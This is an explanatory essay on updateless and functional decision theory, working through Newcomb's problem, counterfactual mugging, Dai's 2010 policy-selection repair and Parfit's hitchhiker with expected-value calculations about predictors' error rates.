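# Choosing a decision procedure in advance: updateless decision theory and the cost of a predictor's rare mistakes

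## What does it mean to choose a decision procedure instead of an act?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of how a rational agent should choose. Under most decision theories, an agent considers the acts open to her now and picks the best one, given everything she now knows. An agent who follows UDT instead works out which complete way of responding to the situations she might have met would have been best, judged before she learned which of them she was in, and then does what it prescribes. UDT and functional decision theory (FDT) belong to a small family of theories that competes with the two views that dominate the academic debate, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Philosophers such as David Gauthier explored related ideas from the 1980s on, but the theories date from about 2009, when the computer engineer Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the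 Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, began to work them out.

All these theories lead to the same choice in most everyday situations. They disagree when someone predicts what an agent will do and acts on the prediction, most sharply when the prediction is wrong.

### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

The rival theories all start from an act's expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose passing is worth 100 to her, studying costs her 10, and studying raises her chance of passing from 30% to 80%. The expected utility of studying is then 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, and the expected utility of not studying is 0.3 × 100 = 30, so she should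 study.

The student might instead argue that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she does better not to study. This argument appeals to dominance, the principle that one should prefer an act that does better than another in every possible state of the world. It fails here because studying affects which state comes about. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the general rule that the states used to compare acts must be independent of those acts. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about what kind of independence this requires, as Newcomb's problem shows.

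Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a 99% accuracy record has already predicted her choice and left. He put the million in B if he expected her to take only B, and otherwise he left B empty.

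Dollars stand for utility here. Agents who take only B average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Agents who take both boxes average 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. But the money is already in place, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether B is full ($1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000) or empty ($1,000 instead of nothing).

Under EDT, one should choose the act that is the best news, given everything one knows. News that the agent has taken only B would make it 99% likely that B is full, so a follower of EDT one-boxes. Under CDT, one should choose the act that causes the best expected results. Nothing the agent does now can alter the contents of B, so a follower of CDT assigns a fixed probability q to B being full. One-boxing then has an expected value of $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever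 q is. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes that an evidential agent maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among those who in fact do a, while a causal agent maximises E(U(a)), the average utility that would result if an outside intervention set the act to a.

One-boxing can have the higher evidential expected value even when the predictor is often wrong. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. One-boxing still averages $750,000, compared with $251,000 for two-boxing. At these stakes, one-boxing has the higher average whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

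One-boxers end up richer in Newcomb's problem, but causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They also have a case of their own, the smoking lesion. In this imaginary world, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers are more likely to have the lesion, so choosing to smoke would be bad news, and on the usual reading a follower of EDT abstains. A follower of CDT smokes, because abstaining does not prevent cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent who one-boxes and also smokes, because a predictor models the agent's reasoning and a lesion does not. Sjölander finds that decades of argument have produced no consensus on which theory captures rational behaviour.

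### Acts, policies and procedures

An act is something the agent does on one occasion, such as taking both boxes. A policy assigns an act to every observation she might make. The difference hardly matters in Newcomb's original problem, because she learns nothing about box B before she chooses, but it does matter if she can look inside the box first.

In a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills B if he expects the agent to leave A behind when she sees both boxes full. She may see B either full or empty, and she has two possible acts in each case, so there are four policies. Assume his error rate, the probability that his forecast is wrong, is 1% whichever policy she has.

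| If B is full | If B is empty | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| take B alone | take both | $990,010 |
| take B alone | take B alone | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take B alone | $10,010 |

Under the best policy, she leaves $1,000 behind even when she can see that box B is full. Leaving the money looks bad at that point, because she knows the million is there and that taking both boxes would leave her exactly $1,000 richer. Followers of CDT take both. So do followers of EDT, because once they can see that B is full, leaving A is no longer evidence of anything good. As a result, 99% of both groups never see B full. In a review of FDT, Schwarz accepts that taking both boxes is rational and that almost all those who irrationally take one end up with the million.

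Ranking policies this way means judging them *ex ante*, "from before". Cooper and colleagues explain the term as what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, point before she found herself in the problem. The acts and payoffs in the table stay the same, but one now evaluates policies instead of acts, and does so from that earlier point.

A decision procedure is the rule, thought of as a program, that takes what an agent knows and observes and returns an act. Running the procedure on every possible observation gives a policy, but different procedures can produce the same policy, just as two programs can sort a list by different steps. In an example from Yudkowsky, a being called Alpha inspects agents' code. It rewards only code that picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and it punishes agents who reach the same option by another computation.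 An agent facing Alpha therefore has reason to care how she arrives at her choice. Newcomb's predictor responds only to what she will choose, so in that problem it is enough to compare procedures by the policies they produce.

Choosing a procedure is sometimes just a roundabout way of choosing an act. The game theorist Caspar Oesterheld discusses this in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. In the games he studies, players submit computer programs that play for them. Submitting a program that loops ten times and then cooperates is as good as deciding to cooperate. The game changes when each program receives the other's source code as input, because one player's program can then respond to how the other's works. A predictor puts an ordinary agent in a similar position, because he acts before she does and what he does depends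 on what her procedure would return.

In his 2020 essay "Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory", the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper treats decision theory as the question of what source code an agent should be running. He thinks people go wrong when they imagine that the agent facing the boxes has a free will no one could have predicted, since the problem stipulates that someone predicted her choice. He grants that an agent who follows causal decision theory makes the best of a bad situation by taking both boxes, but he thinks her mistake is following that theory in the first place. His account does not require backward causation. The prediction and the act agree because both result from code that existed before either of them.

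The formal theory grew from a similar framing of the problem in Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), where an agent has access to its own source code S and a string X of memories and sensory data, and must choose an output Y.

Yudkowsky, though an ally, objects to Casper's wording. He replies that when an agent stands in front of the boxes, her code is already fixed, and her deliberation settles what that code returns. The correction matters because it is doubtful that anyone is ever in a position to choose their source code. It also makes the theory less exotic than Casper's slogan suggests. The agent reasons to a conclusion, as anyone does, while taking into account that a good predictor will have anticipated it.

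### Precommitments, dispositions and reasoning

There are several ways to end up as a one-boxer, and arguments in this area often slide from one to another.

A precommitment is a step taken beforehand that fixes or forces one's later act. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, 2015) describes one in which an agent, before facing Newcomb's boxes, may pay $300,000 to sign a contract under which she owes $2,000 if she two-boxes. Once she has signed, taking the second box gains her $1,000 and costs her $2,000, so even a follower of CDT will leave it. If the predictor makes his forecast after the signing and with the same 99% accuracy, she averages $990,000 − $300,000 = $690,000, compared with $11,000 if she doesn't sign and takes both boxes, so a follower of CDT would sign. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would refuse a similar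 contract against smoking in the lesion case, because signing it does nothing to prevent the cancer, whereas binding herself before the prediction helps cause the million to be there. Precommitment is therefore common ground between the theories, since it works by changing the incentives or the options and needs no new theory of rational choice.

A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way. It removes no options and adds no penalty to any of them. Someone who expects to meet the predictor might train herself to take only one box, and causal decision theorists can approve of the training. According to the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational. On this view, a two-boxer may have prepared badly, but she chooses well given her situation. The value of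 the disposition gives her a reason to acquire it beforehand, but not a reason to one-box when the choice comes.

An agent can reason as if she were choosing her decision procedure without having taken any earlier step to commit to it. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares describe an agent who regards herself as one instance of a decision algorithm, considers what would happen if that algorithm produced different outputs, and chooses the output that tends to give the best results. In Newcomb's problem, she supposes that her reasoning ends in "take only B", notes that an accurate predictor would have predicted this, and takes only B. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as an advantage over contracts, which require foresight and cost money, because their agent acts as she would ideally have precommitted to act without needing a contract.

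Suppose someone first hears of Newcomb's problem when she faces the boxes, so she has had no chance to prepare by committing or training herself to take only one. A causal decision theorist would say that preparing would have been worthwhile, but that it is now too late and she should take the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares would tell her to leave it. They may all agree about which kind of agent ends up richer and still disagree about what she has reason to do.

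Calling a procedure "best" also requires a measure. Sjölander complains that decision theorists often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance, and he proposes comparing the average results of imposing each theory on a whole population. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise use the average utility an agent would get if she faced a dilemma repeatedly. Because both measures are averages, a loss of L in a situation that arises with probability ε lowers a policy's average by only ε × L. Even a ruinous loss therefore has little effect on the average if the situation is rare enough.

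In the transparent-box case, an agent who follows the best policy gives up $1,000 just after becoming a millionaire. In other cases, the loss can be worse. Casper accepts that the code worth running will sometimes prescribe the worse act in a mistake case, a situation the agent faces only because the predictor forecast her behaviour wrongly. She may know exactly what she will lose by following her procedure, and that its benefits arose in other situations. If that procedure is the best one overall, should she follow it even there?

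## How does updateless decision theory pick a procedure?

UDT uses a calculation to determine what makes a procedure best. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an agent with source code S and input X can't choose its output Y just by running S, because Dai wants to know what S should be in the first place. He therefore asks what would follow if S returned Y on input X rather than some other output Z.

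### The world as a program

Some of the consequences are purely mathematical. If another program calls S as a subroutine with input X, it receives Y, and the rest of its run may differ from what would have followed Z. Dai also counts programs that never call S. A program may use a different subroutine, S′, that always gives the same output as S, so S′ also returns Y on input X. This is logical dependence, the relation between two processes whose results must agree because they compute the same function. Looser links matter too, as when S′ returns only the first bit of S's output.

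Dai then treats the physical universe as one more program with S somewhere inside it. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, the world program runs S when the agent chooses, and it runs S or something that tracks S when the predictor makes his forecast. The agent doesn't know exactly which program describes her universe, so she works with a list of candidates and has preferences about how each of them runs. If her preferences about one candidate don't depend on what happens in another, she can represent them by giving each program a probability and each possible run a utility. She then scores every possible output Y:

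score of Y = sum over programs of (probability of the program) × (expected utility of its run if S returns Y on input X)

She returns the output with the highest score.

The probabilities in this formula are her prior, the ones she held before receiving X. UDT skips the first step an ordinary Bayesian agent would take, which is to update on X by setting the probability of every program that conflicts with X to zero and scaling up the rest until they sum to 1.

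Updating leaves out the programs that never give S the input X, but this usually makes no difference. If those programs would run the same way whatever S returned on X, they add the same amount to every output's score, so leaving them out doesn't change which output scores highest. Scaling up the weights of the remaining programs by the same factor doesn't change it either. Updating changes the choice only if some program that never gives S the input X still depends on what S would return on it, which can happen when the program contains a predictor.

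### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's main example is a problem called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and he is asking for the money.

Dai writes this as a short program that takes the result of the toss and gives the agent a starting balance of $100. On heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S agrees to pay. On tails, it calls a function that predicts what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is that S would pay. The agent wants to maximise the average of the two final balances, which are as follows if the predictor is never wrong.

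| Policy | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay when asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent who updates on seeing heads drops the tails column. She then compares only losing $0 with losing $100, so she refuses to pay, as followers of both CDT and EDT do. A follower of UDT keeps both columns and pays, even though she knows that the coin has landed heads and that she won't receive the $10,000.

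Paying is the better policy even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Let a be the probability that his forecast is right, whichever policy the agent has. If she pays, she ends with $0 on heads and an average of $100 + $10,000a on tails, so her overall average is $50 + $5,000a. If she refuses, she keeps $100 on heads and averages $100 + $10,000(1 − a) on tails, because he sometimes rewards her by mistake. Her overall average is then $5,100 − $5,000a. Paying is better when 10,000a > 5,050, or a > 0.505. At 99% accuracy, paying averages $5,000 and refusing averages $150.

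A biased coin makes the policy look stranger. *SUDT*, a post that presents a simplified version of the theory, describes a predictor whose coin had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing the way it did. If the predictor is perfect, uses Dai's stakes, and asks for money only on that rare result, the policy of paying gains 0.999 × $10,000 = $9,990 on average and costs 0.001 × $100 = $0.10. Paying would still be the better policy if the predictor asked for $9 million, provided that dollars still stood for utility and the agent had that much to lose.

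These results depend on the prior. In *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, an online discussion, one participant points out that the usual thought experiments stipulate what the agent believes about the possible worlds. Outside those experiments, she would pay because she thinks such a predictor is more likely to exist than an "anti-mugger", presumably someone who rewards people for being disposed to refuse. If her prior gave the two equal weight and they offered equal rewards, the rewards would cancel, leaving only the $100 cost, and under UDT she would refuse.

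### Learning without updating

Dai uses an urn of five red and five white balls to show that an agent who never updates can still learn. Someone draws the balls one by one without putting them back, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour that then appears, so a confident mistake lowers her score more than a cautious one. Dai's program covers all 10! = 3,628,800 orders in which the balls could come out, and at each draw it gives S the list of colours so far.

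Suppose the first ball is red. Only the orders that begin with red give S the input "red". Nobody is predicting S, so its answer to that input has no effect on the other orders, and they don't affect the comparison, as described above. In four ninths of the orders that begin with red, the second ball is red too. If a colour appears with frequency f and the agent states probability q, her average score is f log q + (1 − f) log(1 − q), which is highest when q = f. S therefore returns 4/9, as a Bayesian would after seeing one red ball. In general, it returns the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. Once all five red balls have been drawn, it returns 0, and the remaining draws don't lower her score.

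The agent uses the evidence to choose which entry in her policy to follow, without revising the probability of any program.

### The repair of 2010

Dai's original rule selects the best output for the input received, considering that input alone. In 2010 he found a case where this fails. Two copies of the same agent receive different numbers, 1 and 2, and each must answer A or B. Each gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match.

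The copy with number 1 asks what would follow if S returned A on input 1, which requires an assumption about what S returns on input 2. If it assumes that S would also return A on input 2, then by symmetry B on input 1 would mean B on input 2, and the copies would earn nothing either way. If it instead assumes that S would return the opposite answer on input 2, A and B look equally good, so it breaks the tie by choosing A, the first in the list. The copy with number 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they earn nothing.

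The rule would work if the copy with number 1 were sure that the other would say B, and the copy with number 2 were sure that the other would say A. But the coordination would then come entirely from these beliefs, and the rule does not explain where they came from. Dai says he had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would automatically yield the best overall strategy, in a passage reproduced in the discussion of *UDT1.01*, a 2024 series of posts aimed at turning UDT into a workable algorithm.

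The same thing can go wrong with a single agent. Someone flips a coin, shows it to her, and offers her $10 or $20, but he pays only if she would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If she assumes she would have chosen $10 in the other case, then $10 is her best choice. *UDT1.01* compares the versions of her in the two situations to players in a game who want the same thing. They can get stuck on a pair of choices that neither can improve on alone, even though another pair would be better for both.

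Dai's repair is to choose the whole policy at once. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out both versions of the rule precisely, and in slightly simpler notation the repaired one is:

π* = the policy π that maximises the sum over worlds w of P(w) × U(w, π)

on observing x, do π*(x)

Here P(w) is the prior probability of world w, and U(w, π) is the utility of what happens in w if the agent's policy is π. Since x doesn't appear in the first line, the agent could do that calculation once and look up her answers afterwards. In the game with the two numbers, she compares four policies. "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" each earn both copies $10, and the other two earn nothing. The two winning policies still tie, but the copies run the same code and break the tie the same way, so they choose the same policy and give different answers. Agents with different code or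 preferences have no such guarantee.

The repaired rule, which Dai named UDT1.1, takes an enormous amount of computation. For example, an agent who acts at ten successive steps, with two possible acts at each step and one of two observations between steps, could face any of 1,023 situations. She therefore has 2^1,023 policies to compare, a number with 308 digits. *UDT1.01* describes the running time as double-exponential and adds that the agent needs to know from the start how her environment would respond to every policy. An agent who updates can learn much of this as she goes, but UDT1.1 takes it from the prior, and the theory does not explain how the prior came to contain it.

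### Why rank policies?

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call this "policy selection" and offer a general argument for it. An agent who selects policies can always pick one that uses her observations exactly as an updating agent would, but an updating agent can't always imitate the best policy. So policy selection never does worse, and sometimes does better, as long as one measures results by the prior. Critics will question that condition, since an agent who has already seen where she is may wonder why the prior still matters.

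In their blackmail example, a researcher who can predict an automated stock trader has written a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. Once he releases it, only a payment of $100 million from the trader will stop it. The cautious researcher releases the virus only if he is confident that the trader will pay. A trader that follows CDT would pay once the virus was out, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so the researcher releases it. A trader that selects policies compares "pay if blackmailed" with "refuse if blackmailed" and chooses to refuse, because that policy keeps the virus from ever being released.

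Soares and Fallenstein assume a perfect predictor. Suppose instead that the researcher's predictions are wrong 5% of the time. A trader with a policy of paying would lose $100 million 95% of the time, or $95 million on average. A trader with a policy of refusing would face the virus 5% of the time and lose $150 million, or $7.5 million on average. Refusing is still much the better policy. But when the researcher errs, the refusing trader must now follow its policy even though it knows that the virus is out and that paying would save it $50 million.

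### Functional decision theory and its neighbours

Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT along similar lines. An agent who follows FDT chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is computed, including in her own head, in a copy of her, or in a predictor's model of her. As first published, the theory had her choose only the output for her present observation, as Dai's 2009 theory did. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which she chooses a whole policy, which removes the flaw Dai found.

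MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate two questions that discussions of FDT and UDT tend to conflate. The first is whether the agent evaluates her options before or after taking her observations into account. The second is how she works out the consequences of an option. She can treat it as evidence (EDT), as a physical intervention (CDT), or as a change in what her code returns everywhere it runs (the functional approach).

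A decision problem can be drawn as a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects, with one node for the agent's act and another for the rule that produces it. The predictor's forecast depends on the rule. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) calculates E[U | do(act), observations], the expected utility of imposing an act from outside, given what she has seen. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) calculates E[U | do(rule)], the expected utility of imposing a rule on every instance of her code, without conditioning on her observations. Comparing rules and leaving out observations both matter. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent who compared rules but still assumed that box B was full because she could see that it was would take both boxes.

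Combining the two answers to one question with the three answers to the other gives six theories. The table shows how an agent following each theory acts in Newcomb's problem, in the version with transparent boxes, and in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

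| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, B full | Against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | take B alone | take both | cooperate |
| CDT | take both | take both | defect |
| FDT with updating | take B alone | take both | cooperate |
| EDT without updating | take B alone | take B alone | cooperate |
| CDT without updating | take B alone | take B alone | defect |
| FDT | take B alone | take B alone | cooperate |

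With transparent boxes, agents following any of the three theories that update take both boxes, and agents following any of the three that don't update leave the $1,000. FDT's unusual choice here comes entirely from not updating, rather than from its special notion of consequences. Even a CDT agent leaves the $1,000 if it evaluates rules by the prior, because its rule was in place before the forecast and helped to cause it. The same agent still defects against a copy of itself, because its rule has no physical effect on the copy's rule.

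Refusing to update can also correct EDT when it favors an action that is evidence of a good outcome but doesn't cause it. *UDT1.01* describes a homeowner whose house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost her $10,000. A perfect predictor sends her a letter if exactly one of two things is true: she has termites, or she will respond to the letter by sending him $100. Once the letter arrives, paying would be evidence that she has no termites, so a follower of EDT pays. Judged by the prior, paying is a bad policy. It doesn't change her chance of termites, so she still loses an average of $100 to them. She also gets the letter 99% of the time and pays $100 each time, which raises her average loss to $199. With a policy of refusing, her average loss is only $100.

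It isn't entirely clear where Dai's theory belongs in the table. He meant it to reason from evidence, but about the outputs of algorithms. MacDermott and colleagues group UDT with FDT because the two appear to aim at the same notion of dependence, though they note that the theories are hard to compare because neither has a full formal definition.

### What the formula leaves open

The hardest part of the calculation is evaluating the phrase "if S returns Y on input X". S is a fixed program, so it returns only one thing on X. If it returns "pay", the statement that it returns "refuse" is false in the same way as 7 × 8 = 54. The agent must still estimate what would happen if that statement were true. Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this, and that one would still have to specify how to compute probabilities under an impossible supposition.

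Dai assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow supplies reasonable beliefs about mathematical facts she hasn't worked out. He calls how this would work an open problem. He also treats maximising expected utility under mathematical uncertainty as a placeholder until someone finds the right method. Another open problem is how to translate a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

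Soares and Fallenstein describe one attempt to replace the intuition with formal proofs. Their algorithm lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks each policy for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the outcome follows if the agent's program returns it. The algorithm selects the first policy for which it finds such a proof. In the blackmail case, it can prove that a trader that refuses never faces the virus, so it selects refusal.

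The method goes wrong because a false statement implies everything. Suppose the algorithm evaluates a trivial program that always returns "low", where "high" would earn 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. One can prove that the program doesn't return "medium", and therefore that if it did, it would earn 3, or any other amount. The algorithm may then name "medium" as the best choice. An agent who applies the algorithm to herself avoids this problem. If the axioms proved that she would reject some policy, the algorithm could select that policy and contradict the proof, so consistent axioms can't prove this.

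Even then, the algorithm needs an unlimited ability to tell whether a proof exists, and it gives no guidance when outcomes depend on chance and no proof can guarantee them. An agent that uses it can also do worse because it predicts well. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, a person and an agent each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each receives the number of dollars they wrote if the two numbers add up to no more than 10. The person expects the agent to foresee her choice, so she writes 9. The agent does foresee it, so the best it can do is write 1.

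FDT has a related problem with getting the evidence it requires. An experimenter can, in principle, find the numbers CDT requires by assigning acts to people at random and recording the results. Nobody knows how to run the corresponding experiment on a logical fact, by making one program return something different everywhere at once. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we can't yet say, even in principle, how a follower of FDT could learn what she needs to know. They suggest EDT without updating as a probable substitute, because it needs only observed correlations and seems to differ from FDT only in problems, such as the smoking lesion, that some philosophers consider badly defined.

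UDT's formula also takes the prior as given. The agent uses the probabilities she held before her observations, but the formula doesn't specify how far back to go. If she goes back far enough, she may rank policies by beliefs she now knows to be badly wrong.

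## Why does it pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker?

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller has just arrived in town after a driver gave her a lift out of the desert. If she follows UDT, she decides what to do next using the beliefs she held only a few hours earlier, when the driver was deciding whether to take her.

### A traveller who can't lie

The case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert where the only other driver is a stranger. He promises the stranger a great reward for a lift home, but he can pay it only once they arrive. Parfit is "transparent", meaning he can't lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he was home, so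 he knows he would break his promise. The stranger can tell, and Parfit spends the night in the desert. If he had been disposed to keep promises even at a cost to himself, he would have got home.

Parfit argues that he can't simply decide to keep his promise, even though making that decision would get him home, because he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. To make the decision sincerely, he would have to believe that he sometimes acts against his own interests, and he knows that he never does.

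Preston Greene's *Rationality and Success* (2013) spells out several further assumptions the story needs. The traveller cares only about getting home and keeping his money, so promises and gratitude don't influence him. He cannot bind himself to pay, and the driver cannot impose a penalty for refusing that is as large as the reward. If the traveller could bind himself, he would face a different decision, and even a follower of CDT might choose to bind himself.

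Greene also argues that Parfit's notion of transparency is the wrong one, because the driver wants to know whether the traveller will pay, and her present beliefs are only a clue to that. A traveller could promise sincerely, pass any lie detector, and then change her mind on arrival, and the driver would still lose his money. Always doing what is best for her at the time harms an agent here only if someone can reliably predict what she will do.

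Yudkowsky and Soares raise the stakes and give the driver an error rate. Their traveller is dying, and being left in the desert would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to him. He can't enforce the agreement, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares assume she is clever enough to know what she would do in the city. If she wouldn't pay, promising to pay would be a lie, so the driver can predict whether she will pay by detecting whether she is lying.

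### Why followers of CDT and EDT refuse

Once in the city, a follower of CDT asks what paying would cause. It can't cause her rescue, which has already happened, so she refuses because paying would only make her $1,000 poorer.

A follower of EDT takes only one box in Newcomb's original problem, but here she too refuses to pay, because she already knows that the driver rescued her. The probability of rescue is 1 whether or not she pays, so paying is evidence only that she will have $1,000 less. Given that she is in the city, paying is worth $999,000 and refusing is worth $1,000,000 under both CDT and EDT.

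According to *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, a follower of CDT "dies in the desert" because she knows that her later self will see nothing to gain by paying. She would bind herself to pay if she could, and so would a follower of EDT. Without a way to do so, neither can honestly promise the money, so the driver almost always leaves them behind.

### What a policy of paying is worth

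A follower of UDT compares two policies for the observation "I am in town", paying and not paying, using the probabilities she held before the driver decided. Let p be the probability that he predicts correctly, whichever policy she has, and let being left in the desert have a utility of zero.

| Policy | If the driver is right | If the driver is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay in town | she rides and pays: $999,000 | he leaves her behind: $0 | p × $999,000 |
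| refuse in town | he leaves her behind: $0 | she rides free: $1,000,000 | (1 − p) × $1,000,000 |

Paying is better when 999,000p > 1,000,000 − 1,000,000p, that is, when p is above 1,000,000 ÷ 1,999,000, or about 0.50025. At 99% accuracy, paying averages $989,010 and refusing averages $10,000.

So she pays, though she knows that she is in town. If her procedure returned "refuse" on that observation, the driver would probably have left her behind. To reach this result, she only has to choose without updating on having arrived; she doesn't need the more exotic parts of the theory. As with the transparent boxes, even a follower of CDT would pay if she ranked rules by her prior.

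She also doesn't pay out of respect for promises. If she lied so well that the driver could only guess whether she would pay, paying would average $499,500 and refusing $500,000, so UDT would have her promise to pay and then keep the money. Parfit likewise observes that a purely self-interested person may do best by seeming trustworthy without being so, which is why his traveller has to be transparent.

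The threshold is so low only because a life is worth far more than the fare. If rescue is worth L and the fare is f, paying is the better policy when the driver's accuracy, p, exceeds L ÷ (2L − f). Parfit's original traveller risks only an uncomfortable night. If he would give $1,500 to avoid it and has promised $1,000, paying is the better policy only if the driver is right more than 75% of the time.

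The driver may also be better at spotting one kind of traveller than the other. Suppose he picks up 60% of those who would pay and 59% of those who wouldn't. He can barely tell them apart, but paying still averages $599,400 and refusing $590,000. Raising the traveller's chance of survival by one percentage point is worth $10,000 to her, far more than the fare. Arbital's entry likewise notes that the problem arises even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces.

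### Who bears the driver's mistakes

The driver can make two kinds of mistake. He can disbelieve an honest traveller and leave her in the desert, or he can believe a cheat and give her a free ride.

The first error mostly harms the honest traveller, who loses her life while the driver loses a fare. At 99% accuracy, this happens to one honest traveller in a hundred and lowers the average for her policy by $9,990. The second error harms the driver, who makes the trip without being paid, and leaves the cheat better off than anyone else in the story. A driver who trusted people more readily would abandon fewer honest travellers but carry more cheats.

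If a traveller reaches town and pays, the driver predicted her correctly. Only a cheat can reach town because of the driver's mistake. The driver can also mistakenly leave an honest traveller in the desert, but she has no decision left to make there. Her policy therefore never requires her to choose a disaster knowingly. At most, she has to pay $1,000 just after gaining a million, so the hitchhiker is an easy test of UDT.

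### The same problem with boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares call paying the driver "precisely equivalent" to leaving the $1,000 in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. The rescue corresponds to a full box B, and the fare to the $1,000 in box A. In both problems, the agent learns that she has the larger benefit, worth $1,000,000, before she decides whether to give up the $1,000.

Suppose the traveller starts with $1,000, which counts toward her total unless she pays it to the driver. At 99% accuracy, paying then averages $990,010, the same as for an agent who leaves the $1,000 when she sees that B is full but takes both boxes when B is empty. Refusing averages $11,000, the same as for an agent who always takes both. The only difference is that a traveller stranded in the desert has no choice left to make, while an agent who finds B empty does.

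Greene calls such cases "open" Newcomb problems and credits Allan Gibbard and William Harper with an early version, in which the subject opens the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000 in the other box. They used it to answer the complaint that followers of CDT end up poor in Newcomb's problem, since followers of EDT also end up poor once the box is open.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the effect on EDT a serious fault, because a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. A follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in box B. If the predictor foresees the blindfold, wearing it turns the problem back into Newcomb's original one and raises her average from $11,000 to $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for it. A follower of UDT would gain nothing from a blindfold, because she would leave the $1,000 whether or not she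 saw what was in box B.

If the two problems are equivalent, it is odd that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the wording is responsible, since Newcomb's problem draws attention to money left in a box and Parfit's hitchhiker to a death in the desert. The hitchhiker problem also has a moral side, because a traveller who refuses to pay betrays the driver who saved her life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

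That conclusion also weakens the support their own theory gets from the hitchhiker problem. Many people feel that the traveller should pay, but perhaps because she promised to, and by stipulation she doesn't care about promises.

A case from the philosopher John Broome removes most of the moral element, and Greene shows that it has the same structure. A shepherd leading his flock down a narrow pass meets a wolf. If the wolf attacks, it will probably catch only a scrawny sheep, but half the flock will die of fright or go over a cliff. Both would do better if the wolf let the flock through and the shepherd then gave it his best lamb. Once the flock is safe, the shepherd has nothing to gain by giving up the lamb, but the wolf can predict what he intends to do and attacks if he is the kind of shepherd who would keep it.

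Few people would say that a shepherd owes a lamb to a wolf, so anyone who thinks he should still hand it over has an intuition that favours UDT. A reader who would pay the driver but not give the wolf the lamb was probably thinking of the promise to the driver.

### Parfit's verdict

Parfit uses the case to examine the Self-interest Theory and doesn't conclude that paying is rational. On this theory, it is irrational for anyone to do what he believes will be worse for himself. The stranded traveller seems to be a problem for the theory, because he follows it perfectly and is worse off as a result. Parfit answers that the theory applies to changes of character as well as to acts. If being trustworthy would be better for the traveller and he can make himself so, it is irrational for him not to. Parfit compares the theory to a doctor who advises a patient to move to a healthier climate and isn't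 to blame if the patient stays and dies.

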